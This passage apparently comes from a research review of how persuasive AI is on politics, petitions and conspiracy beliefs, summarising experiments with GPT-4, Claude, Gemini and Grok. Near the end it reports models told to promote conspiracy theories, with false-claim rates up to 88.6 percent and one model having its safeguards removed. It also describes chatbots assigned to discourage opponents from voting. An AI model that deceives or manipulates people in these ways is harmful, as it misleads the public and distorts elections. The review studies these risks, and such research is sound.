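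Simchon and colleagues did not include a control group that saw no advertisement, and they did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. They calculate that tailoring would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, but they count people as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement crosses the midpoint of the scale. To defend using such ratings, they cite a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* also reports that people gave higher ratings to messages matched to their ideology, and that they said they would donate slightly more to politicians who used such messages.

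The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions do, because the papers compare different things. Simchon and colleagues compared messages that suit the reader with messages that don't. The equivalent comparison in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment is between messages tailored to true details about the reader and messages tailored to false ones. The messages based on true details also did better on average, and significantly better on NATO. But a campaign that decides against tailoring would send everyone its best general message, and tailoring had no advantage over that.

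*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from experiments in May 2024. GPT-4 argued against participants' existing positions on immigration (1,862 people) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). All the approaches tested moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. Tailored messages did no better than generic ones, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalization also added little in conversations.

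Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that none of this proves tailoring can't work. Tailoring has worked with advertisements made by people. In 2022 Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested video advertisements for an immigration bill and for universal basic income on more than 23,000 Americans, then used the responses to predict which advertisement would work best for each person. In a second round of more than 5,000 people, the control group received only basic information about the policy. According to MIT News, choosing the advertisement by a single trait, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the advertisement that had done best overall. Using more traits added nothing, and the gain varied a lot between the two policies.

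Tappin and colleagues knew how thousands of people had reacted to each advertisement, whereas GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to a reader from only a description of them. That may well explain why tailoring helped in Tappin's study but not in the GPT-4 study. If so, tailoring would become expensive again, because campaigns would have to pay for the testing. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that such data is much harder for political campaigns to get than for companies, which can see whether somebody bought the product.

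### The size of the effects

Newer models have written messages with somewhat larger effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults read 200-word messages to compare them with conversations, which moved opinion further. The messages moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. These effects are about twice what Bai and colleagues found for GPT-3, but close to the 6.2 points for GPT-4's untailored messages in 2023. It is hard to judge progress by comparing studies, though, because the effect depends so much on the topic. For GPT-4's untailored messages, it ranged from 1 point on renewable energy, which nearly everyone already supported, to 12 on sanctions against China. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) concluded that building larger models would not make static messages much more persuasive.

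Material made by people also has large effects in surveys. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds raised support for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, about four times the 3.2-point average in field experiments on ballot measures. A second video, against a higher minimum wage, had an effect of 5.9 points after adjustment for differences between samples. So the gap between surveys and field experiments is not unique to language models.

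The effects of early models' messages look modest by this standard. In the earlier example, where public opinion follows a bell curve, a shift of 3 scale points raises support for a policy by about 4 percentage points. Campaign mailings on ballot measures have achieved nearly as much among real voters, even though many of them ignored the mailings. Nothing in these first studies suggested that a model's text was more persuasive than a competent leaflet.

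### Cheaper writing

Language models first made persuasive text easier to produce. *Generative propaganda* compares the output of a Russian-backed propaganda website before and after it adopted AI tools, and finds that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects afterward. In a survey experiment, participants read articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. The newer articles were no less credible or persuasive, according to Dolan's (2025) summary in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*.

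More articles do not necessarily bring more readers. Free text saves little for a campaign that pays for postage or airtime, because writing is a small part of the bill. The saving matters more where distribution costs almost nothing, as in comment sections, networks of fake accounts and letters to politicians. Bai and colleagues worry about all of these, and point out that letters from invented constituents could mislead politicians about public opinion without persuading any voters. Goldstein and colleagues add that a propagandist could make the same claim in many differently worded articles, which would seem to come from independent sources. Each reader in their experiment saw only one article per topic, so it could not measure the effect of repetition.

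Cheap drafts also let a campaign choose among many versions. Bai and colleagues had people pick the most promising of five model-written messages. The chosen messages did 0.9 points better than unselected ones, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.01 to 1.88). Testing drafts on a sample of voters should work better than guessing, but the campaign would then be paying for testing instead of writing.

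### Labels that identify the author

Most participants in the early experiments assumed that a person had written what they read. Labels, which the European Union's AI Act requires on some AI-generated content, should make a message less persuasive if readers distrust machines. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this in 2024 on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read a model's message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. Some saw it attributed to an expert AI model, some saw it attributed to a human policy expert, and some saw no author named.

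Support moved by 9.7 points on average, but this figure compares people's answers before and after reading, with no control group, so it isn't comparable with the effects above. The comparisons between labels are sound because the survey assigned labels at random. Messages labeled as AI-written moved people by 0.1 points more than messages with no label, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so the label could reduce the movement by up to about a sixth, but probably no more. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but only 31 percent of those who saw no label thought a machine wrote the message.

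The comparison with the human expert label is less clear. Messages with the AI label moved people 1.0 point less (difference −1.0, interval −2.9 to 0.8). The gap grew to 1.8 points, close to statistical significance, when Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had not believed their label. Older people moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human expert label. The AI label called the model an expert, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the messages' factual errors by hand, so a plainer label on less carefully edited messages might reduce persuasion more.

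Labels have had an effect in other settings. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes experiments in which the words "AI-written" weakened corrections of false health claims, though less so when the arguments were strong. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 SD and 0.25 SD in two experiments. Images may differ from arguments because readers can judge an argument for a policy without knowing who wrote it, whereas a picture persuades as evidence that something happened and loses that force once viewers know a machine made it.

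Warnings about tailoring have had limited success too. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people a pop-up when a political advertisement might be aimed at their personality, but the targeted advertisements were still more persuasive.

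## Conversations about candidates, policies and political action

In a conversation, people can object to an argument and the model can answer them. In the British experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversations were about 50% more persuasive than static messages. The effect was 2.9 points larger for GPT-4o, whose static messages achieved 6.1 points, and 3.6 points larger for GPT-4.5, whose static messages achieved 6.9.

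Some of that gain may come from length rather than from the back-and-forth. Someone who talks with a model for nine minutes reads far more text, and thinks about the subject for longer, than someone who reads 200 words. An article as long as the conversation might have produced part of the same gain.

Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages designed to make people think an issue through were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This doesn't necessarily contradict the British result. The effects in Argyle's experiments were so small that a format 50% more effective would have added only one or two points, a difference the researchers could easily have missed.

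### Three elections and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested how well chatbots could persuade people about the candidates in three elections and about one policy. In late August and early September 2024 they recruited 2,306 Americans online, of whom 1,063 were Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), and said whom they would vote for and how likely they were to vote. They then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump, and answered the questions again.

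The researchers also randomly assigned participants to name either the policy that mattered most to them or the personal quality they cared about most in a candidate, and the chatbot built its case around the answer. They gave the chatbot the participant's earlier responses and told it to be respectful, positive and fact-based. Its goals were to win support for its candidate, encourage that candidate's supporters to vote and discourage opponents from voting.

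Participants knew they were talking with an AI, but accounts differ on whether they knew its purpose. *Nature* published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies with the article, under the title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. According to the methods text quoted there, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how humans and AI interact. A press summary by Nature Asia (2025) says that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. If the methods text covers everything participants were told, they had less reason to be wary than they would with a chatbot that a campaign openly runs.

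In 2025 Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the Canadian federal election (1,530 people) and the Polish presidential election (2,118 people). All the conversations were about policy. Some chatbots were given restrictions, and those told to avoid facts had less than half the effect. The table shows results for the unrestricted chatbots. Each figure is the difference between people who talked with opposing chatbots, and the figures for candidate preference include 95 percent confidence intervals.

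| Election | Gap in candidate preference (scale points) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The election experiments had no neutral control group, so a gap of 10 points means that two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates moved people about 5 points each. The changes during the conversation are consistent with this. Canadians moved 4.6 points towards Mark Carney or 5.2 towards Pierre Poilievre, depending on which candidate their chatbot favoured, and Poles moved 5.2 points towards their chatbot's candidate. In the United States, splitting the gap evenly would make each chatbot's effect about 1.4 points.

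Most other experiments compare one persuader with a neutral control group, so these one-sided figures are the ones comparable with their results. In the *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that the American conversations increased support for the favoured candidate by around 2 to 3 points. That figure is closer to the gap between the two chatbots than to the average movement either one produced.

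Polish participants also said how they would vote in a runoff between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki, which later took place. The gaps were larger on this question, at 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki. One likely reason is that supporters of the other candidates had to choose between two people they had not favoured.

The largest effects came from Massachusetts, where voters were about to vote on legalizing some psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues divided 501 people by their initial view. Among the 99 strong opponents, a chatbot arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group, though the interval is wide (6.0 to 23.7) because the group was small. Among the 209 strong supporters, a chatbot arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). The other 193 people talked with a chatbot arguing for or against the measure,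 and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart (17.0 to 28.5), or about 11 points of movement for each side.

The conversations also changed some related opinions. People in the middle group who had heard the case for psychedelics ended up 8.9 points more favourable to legalizing drugs in general than those who had heard the case against. Views on cannabis did not detectably differ between the two. Massachusetts had legalized cannabis years earlier, and most people there had presumably made up their minds.

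### Why Americans moved least on their presidential candidates

One chatbot moved opinion by about 11 points on an unfamiliar psychedelics policy, 5 points on Canadian and Polish candidates, and between 1 and 2 points on Harris and Trump. The information account of campaign effects predicts this order, since voters had heard least about psychedelics and most about Trump. Lin and colleagues suggest the same explanation, and they found in an exploratory analysis that people more involved in politics changed their views less.

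Other explanations are possible. Lin and colleagues point out that the American race had two main parties while the others had several. Their American chatbots also had the awkward task of winning over opponents and discouraging them from voting in the same conversation.

The topic of conversation explains only a little of why the effect was smaller in the United States. Discussing policy worked better there than discussing character, and a regression implies a gap between the chatbots of about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for character. But policy conversations in Canada and Poland produced a gap of 10 points.

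Polarization also limited the movement. Many Americans had placed themselves at 0 or 100 before the conversation, so a chatbot that supported their candidate could not move them further. Most of the change in preference came from people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. The experiments covered too few contests, which differed in too many ways, to show how much each of these explanations contributes.

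Comparing the two chatbots within the American experiment avoids some of the differences between countries. The share of people saying they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points (1.2 to 3.1) after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot. The share for Trump rose by 1.4 points (0.6 to 2.3) after a conversation with the pro-Trump chatbot. Voters knew less about Harris, so the information account predicts a larger effect for her, but the intervals overlap too much for the difference to count as evidence.

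### The comparison with campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues described the chatbots as "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads" in the manuscript they submitted to *Nature*. One referee asked them to tone this down, arguing that the effects would resemble those of earlier human persuasion once they corrected for testing many outcomes. The researchers correctly replied that such a correction changes a result's statistical significance but not its size. They added the correction, and their main conclusions held.

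The referee still had a point about the American result, and Lin and colleagues conceded it in an addition to their discussion. According to the published reviews, they wrote that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the American presidential race. One chatbot moved preferences by about 1.4 points, compared with 1.2 for the advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested in 2016 and 0.8 for the 2020 presidential advertisements in the Swayable archive. The chatbots did somewhat better on stated votes, gaining 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the 2016 advertisements.

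A chatbot was perhaps up to two or three times as persuasive as a campaign advertisement in an American presidential race, and the conversation took eight minutes. This comparison is rough because Lin and colleagues asked people to place themselves between two candidates, whereas the 1.2-point figure measures how favourably people saw one of them. Nai and Vargiu, who refereed the article, worried that forcing people to compare the candidates might inflate the effect. Lin and colleagues replied that the effect was similar when they asked people how they would vote and let them choose another candidate or not voting.

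The effects in Canada and Poland were several times larger than those of American advertisements, but this comparison involves different elections as well as different persuaders. Advertisements might also have larger effects in Poland than in the United States. Vargiu and Nai nevertheless suggest in their commentary that conversational AI could be "much more influential than conventional campaign media". The American result alone would not support this suggestion.

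### Chatbots and a campaign video in the same experiment

Testing language models and campaign material on the same sample avoids most of these problems. Chen, Kalla and Le did this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, although their direct comparison is narrower than the title suggests. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 people to one of two issues. Participants assigned to in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants watched an unrelated video, watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video, or talked with one of four models.

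The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video, a difference much too large to attribute to chance. The increase ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

On the minimum wage, participants saw a blank page instead of the campaign video because of a technical fault. Chen, Kalla and Le therefore used a figure from an earlier study, in which the same kind of advertisement had turned 9.7 percent of people against a higher minimum wage. Adjusting for differences between the two samples reduced this to 5.9. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, 2.3 times the adjusted figure but only 1.4 times the original, so the size of their lead depends heavily on the adjustment.

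A second experiment that November tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 6,157 people, but it had no video advertisement for comparison. Therefore, only four of the seven models across the two experiments were compared directly with an advertisement, and on only one issue.

Even the tuition experiment doesn't show whether the chatbots did better because of the model or because of the format. It compares a short video, which has room for perhaps 75 to 150 words at a normal speaking pace, with a typed conversation in which the median chatbot wrote 614 words. People who talked with a chatbot therefore received several times as much argument, chosen partly in response to their replies.

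Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as a static message from the same model. The chatbots were also about one and a half times as persuasive as the tuition video, so the conversational format could explain their whole lead if a static message from the model would only have matched the video.

But in an earlier experiment on the tuition policy by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, an older chatbot with the same format, Claude 3.5, did no better than human persuasion. It raised support by about 13 percentage points. The 2025 models raised support by about 7 points more when arguing for the same policy in the same kind of survey. The participants and instructions may have differed, but a conversation seems to beat a good video only when the model is good enough.

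A cleaner test would compare conversations with people to conversations with models. Lin and colleagues cite Salvi and colleagues (2025) as evidence that AI can outperform humans in such exchanges. Conversations with people do not always persuade, as Working America's canvassers found in 2016.

### Less accurate arguments for candidates on the right

Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to rely on facts, then had a web-searching model from Perplexity rate the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot scored much lower than the pro-Harris one. In their regression, first replies averaged about 53 for the pro-Trump chatbot and 88 for the pro-Harris one. By the fourth message, the averages had risen to about 83 and 92.

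When Lin and colleagues had 12 other models reply to the opening statements of 400 participants, the arguments for Trump were again less accurate. Vargiu and Nai report the same pattern in Canada and Poland, where chatbots promoting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. In Massachusetts, however, the chatbots were generally accurate on both sides of the ballot measure.

The ratings penalized bias as well as factual error. One pro-Harris message scored 25 because it wrongly presented Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, as a policy that Harris still supported. One message praising Harris's transparency and another praising Trump's integrity both scored 0 for being subjective and biased. A message defending Trump's education policy lost most of its points for not mentioning criticisms of it. The chatbots were supposed to be one-sided because their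 task was to persuade, so some of the lost points reflect that task.

Lin and colleagues tried to validate the ratings in two ways. On 207 news articles, a Perplexity model's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the average of three professional fact-checkers, who agreed less closely with one another (0.62). However, this was a different version of the model, and news articles contain fewer matters of opinion than campaign arguments do. The researchers also showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with their ratings, to about 800 Democrats and Republicans. On average, participants agreed with every rating, though only barely in some cases. The difference between the candidates is probably real, but its exact size means little.

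Inaccuracy didn't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. The less accurate pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the opposing one, and conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. Lin and colleagues did not randomly vary accuracy, so their results don't show how persuasive a deliberately dishonest chatbot would be.

### Petitions and donations

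All the results so far are based on survey answers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether conversations also change what people do, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. They assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare and democratic reform. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to sign it, while people in the control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic. The average conversation lasted seven minutes.

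To sign the petition, people who said they were willing had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization behind it, and press a button. The researchers counted only those who finished. The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used different persuasion strategies.

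The first experiment also offered people ways to help the organization with money or work. Those who had talked with the persuasive chatbot gave the organization 8 pence more of their bonus, or about 5 percent of the money available. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep their donation with the organization when they could switch it to another charity. In a task where up to 100 clicks on a screen earned the organization more money, they made only 2.3 more clicks, and this effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty. The chatbots seem to have been better at getting signatures than at getting work or money, although such different outcomes are hard to compare.

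The researchers also reviewed other randomized experiments on petitions and found that the effects in their own study were similar to, and often larger than, those of canvassing and direct messages. But their participants had already agreed to take a paid survey and hold a conversation, while a canvasser cannot assume that people will agree to talk.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no sign that the most persuasive chatbots produced the most signatures. Their first experiment had 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, and the correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

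These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they compare a few versions of the chatbot, not individual people. By the standard formula, the 95 percent interval is roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so even a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The strategies' effects on signatures also ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

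The results for individual strategies are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, telling the chatbot to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardized units, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. Signing rose by about the same amount either way. In the second experiment, this instruction was among the best for changing opinions but produced the fewest extra signatures. Chatbots got more signatures when they helped people make a concrete plan to act, or asked for a small commitment before a larger one. Letting the chatbot combine all the strategies freely worked best, though by a modest margin.

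People's reports of how much they had learned show the same pattern. Versions of the chatbot that people said taught them more had larger effects on opinion, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations with signing were slightly negative and not significant.

The sizes of the effects suggest why. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves at most 6 percent of people across any given threshold, such as the point at which they would be willing to sign. But signing rose by almost 20 percentage points, so most of the extra signatures must have come from people whose opinions had hardly changed, and who already agreed with the petition or nearly did.

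An exploratory analysis by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues supports this. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who had. Campaigners call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. The American election experiment showed the same pattern. Chatbots shifted preferences mostly among opponents of the candidate they promoted, but raised supporters' self-reported likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points. Their attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect.

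Mobilization may be more useful to a campaign than persuasion, as it probably would have been for Working America. A chatbot that changed few minds could still help a campaign if it got supporters to register, donate or vote. However, voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to more demanding actions.

### Stated votes and recorded votes

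Lin and colleagues asked people what they would do if the election were held that day, usually minutes after a chatbot had made its case and before any opponent could answer. They did not measure actual votes, and they told the American participants the purpose of the study before election day to avoid influencing the election. As a result, nobody knows how many of the people who changed their answer would have changed their vote.

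The petition experiments don't fill this gap. People who sign a petition usually support its cause already, so they don't have to abandon a previous choice as they would when switching candidates. Supporters accounted for most of the effect on signing, so it is weak evidence of how many opponents a chatbot could persuade to change their vote.

Researchers could get better evidence from official election data. American states keep public records of who voted, which would show whether a chatbot had raised turnout. Measuring the chatbot's effect on candidate choice would be harder because the ballot is secret. Researchers could offer the chatbot in randomly chosen precincts and compare the official counts there with those in other precincts, as some of the campaign experiments did with mail and canvassing. They would need many precincts, because an effect of one or two points among people who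 talked with the chatbot would be much smaller in a count that included everyone else.

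## Conversations that reduce or increase belief in conspiracy theories

In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot shifted people's choice of president by one to two points. Some of the same researchers had already used almost the same kind of conversation with people who believed a conspiracy theory, and it shifted their belief in the theory by 12 to 17 points. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people. Psychologists have often argued that believers dismiss any evidence against such theories because the theories satisfy a need, perhaps for control or certainty.

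### Talking believers out of a theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because they didn't address each person's specific evidence. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and their evidence differs from person to person, so a general rebuttal misses most of it. Few human debunkers know enough to answer all of it, but a language model might.

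Participants first described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who had named a real conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above, and randomly divided them into two groups. For one group, they gave the model each person's evidence and rating and instructed it to persuade that person that the theory was wrong. In the other group, the model discussed a neutral topic with each person. Participants knew they were talking with an AI. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, they rated the same statement again.

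In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (13.8 to 19.7). The difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7) in a second experiment with slightly different questions. Costello and colleagues summarize this as a reduction of about 20 percent in the average rating. In the first experiment, 27.4 percent of the debunking group ended below 50, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. Nearly three-quarters of the debunking group therefore still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false.

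The effect lasted at least two months. The researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and by the second survey belief in the theory had not detectably changed since the end of the conversation (a difference of 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3). About 14 percent of participants did not return, but even if all of them had gone back to their original rating, the effect would have been 12.7 points. In Kalla and Broockman's campaign studies, by contrast, the early gains had shrunk or vanished by the later survey.

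Participants in the first experiment also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Their average belief in these fell by 3.05 points (2.2 to 3.9) in the debunking group and did not fall in the control group. Someone who had discussed only the moon landing, for example, might also become slightly less sure that there was a conspiracy behind Princess Diana's death. This spillover was less than a fifth of the effect on the theory under discussion, so the conversations changed that particular belief much more than any general tendency to suspect conspiracies.

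The conversations reduced belief in most kinds of theory, including claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 points). The effect was smaller among people who considered their theory extremely important to their view of the world, at 5.8 points with a wide interval (0.3 to 11.4). A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

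### Errors in the data and a misleading unit

In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems in the 2024 paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their exclusion rules inconsistently and that a programming error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the researchers still report a reduction in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The detailed figures above come from the original manuscript, so some corrected values may differ.

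The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the finding in two separate experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The original researchers have also repeated their study with new participants and a newer model, and found an effect of 13.1 points.

The second 2024 conspiracy experiment and the open conversation about universal basic income in the experiment by Velez and colleagues had nearly the same effect in points out of 100 (12.3 and about 12). In standard deviations, the 2024 effects look much larger, at 1.15 SD and 0.79 SD compared with 0.36 SD for the basic income conversation. Most of that gap comes from the choice of participants. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments started at 50 or above, so their first ratings covered only half the scale, which inflates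 an effect measured in SDs.

The average reduction in conspiracy belief across studies is also well below either of the 2024 figures. Velez and colleagues report that it is 0.45 SD over nine trials in the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomized trials by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg. That average is not far above the effect of the basic income conversation.

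### Facts, format and the messenger

A believer might give in to a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with evidence. They might defer to a machine that seems neutral, be won over by a friendly conversation, or tire of arguing with something that writes so much. The way the researchers asked their questions might also make beliefs appear to change when they hadn't.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested these possibilities on 2,193 Americans. The first changed one feature of the conversation at a time, and the table shows how far belief fell in each version.

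| Change to the standard conversation | Average fall in belief (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Model told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
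| Participant's own evidence left out of the rated statement | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Belief rated before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| Model told not to use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Under that instruction, the model still said the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 percent of its first messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the event, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief still fell by a small amount, 3.8 points, but this may overstate the model's effect because the experiment had no control group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked about something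 unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

The instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters most. It also doesn't show that more facts are always better. The brief version used half as many words and made a third fewer claims, with no sign of a smaller effect. In political conversations, though, the number of facts does seem to matter.

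The other results are less conclusive than the table may suggest. Most of the altered versions had only about 130 participants, and the researchers could reliably detect only differences of 6 to 7 points, more than half the standard effect. They could easily have missed a feature responsible for a quarter of the effect. The warning about the AI's purpose, for instance, might have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points or increased it by as much as 2.5. This uncertainty matters for politics because a campaign that ran a chatbot openly would have to reveal whose side it was on.

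The second experiment tested whether the conversation itself was necessary. Some participants received one message tailored to their theory and their reasons for it, and could not reply. The message lowered belief by 10.3 points relative to the control group, compared with 13.1 for the full conversation. A single message kept about 79 percent of the effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. In the British political experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, static messages had about two-thirds of the effect of conversations, which falls within that range. On both subjects, a chatbot's effect seems to come more from what it writes than from the exchange.

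Deference to AI explains little of the drop in belief. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk with a model but told some of them it was a human expert. Belief fell by a comparable amount whether people thought they were talking with an expert or an AI. The results held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had not changed their mind, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. People who trust AI change their beliefs more, but in three experiments pooled in *Just the Facts*, the effect was still 10.7 points among those with fairly low trust.

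### Theories about events in the news

Old conspiracy theories are easier to debunk because investigators have spent decades collecting evidence against them, and language models have been trained on it. Much less evidence exists in the days after a shocking event. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). All the participants already suspected a conspiracy.

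Some participants talked with a model that argued against their theory, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the debunking conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points for theories about the Trump shooting and 7.5 points for theories about the Kirk shooting. In both cases, it reduced belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts did. These effects are only about half the size of those for theories people chose themselves, though participants believed these theories less strongly to begin with, so their belief had less room to fall.

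In conversations after the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence than it did when discussing older theories, and more often urged people to wait until more was known. This could help explain why the effect was smaller. But the Kirk conversations had a similarly small effect, even though the model had more information and argued much as it did about older theories.

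Costello, Rabb and colleagues also tested whether the conversations made people less suspicious of the next event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second gunman. But the researchers had not registered their plan for the original experiment in advance, so they had more freedom in choosing what to analyse.

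The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was registered in advance and is the better test. A gunman attacked a Mormon church in Michigan two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, and 872 of the participants later answered questions about it. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on their belief in a conspiracy behind this attack (−0.5 points, −3.3 to 2.4). They scored 3.3 points lower on belief in conspiracies in general, but this result was only just significant. Together with the modest spillover in 2024, these results suggest that a chatbot would have to address each new theory as it appeared.

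### Persuading people that a theory is true

In all these experiments the model argued for the better-supported side. If models persuade through evidence, false theories might be harder to promote than to refute. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked participants to name a theory they were unsure about, so that belief could move in either direction, and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, participants' belief in their theory started at 55 out of 100. When the theories were checked against online sources, 91 percent were rated false.

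The table shows how far belief moved during the conversation in the direction the model argued. The researchers did not use a control group because belief had hardly changed in the control groups of earlier experiments.

| Model | Told to promote the theory (points) | Told to debunk it (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
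| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

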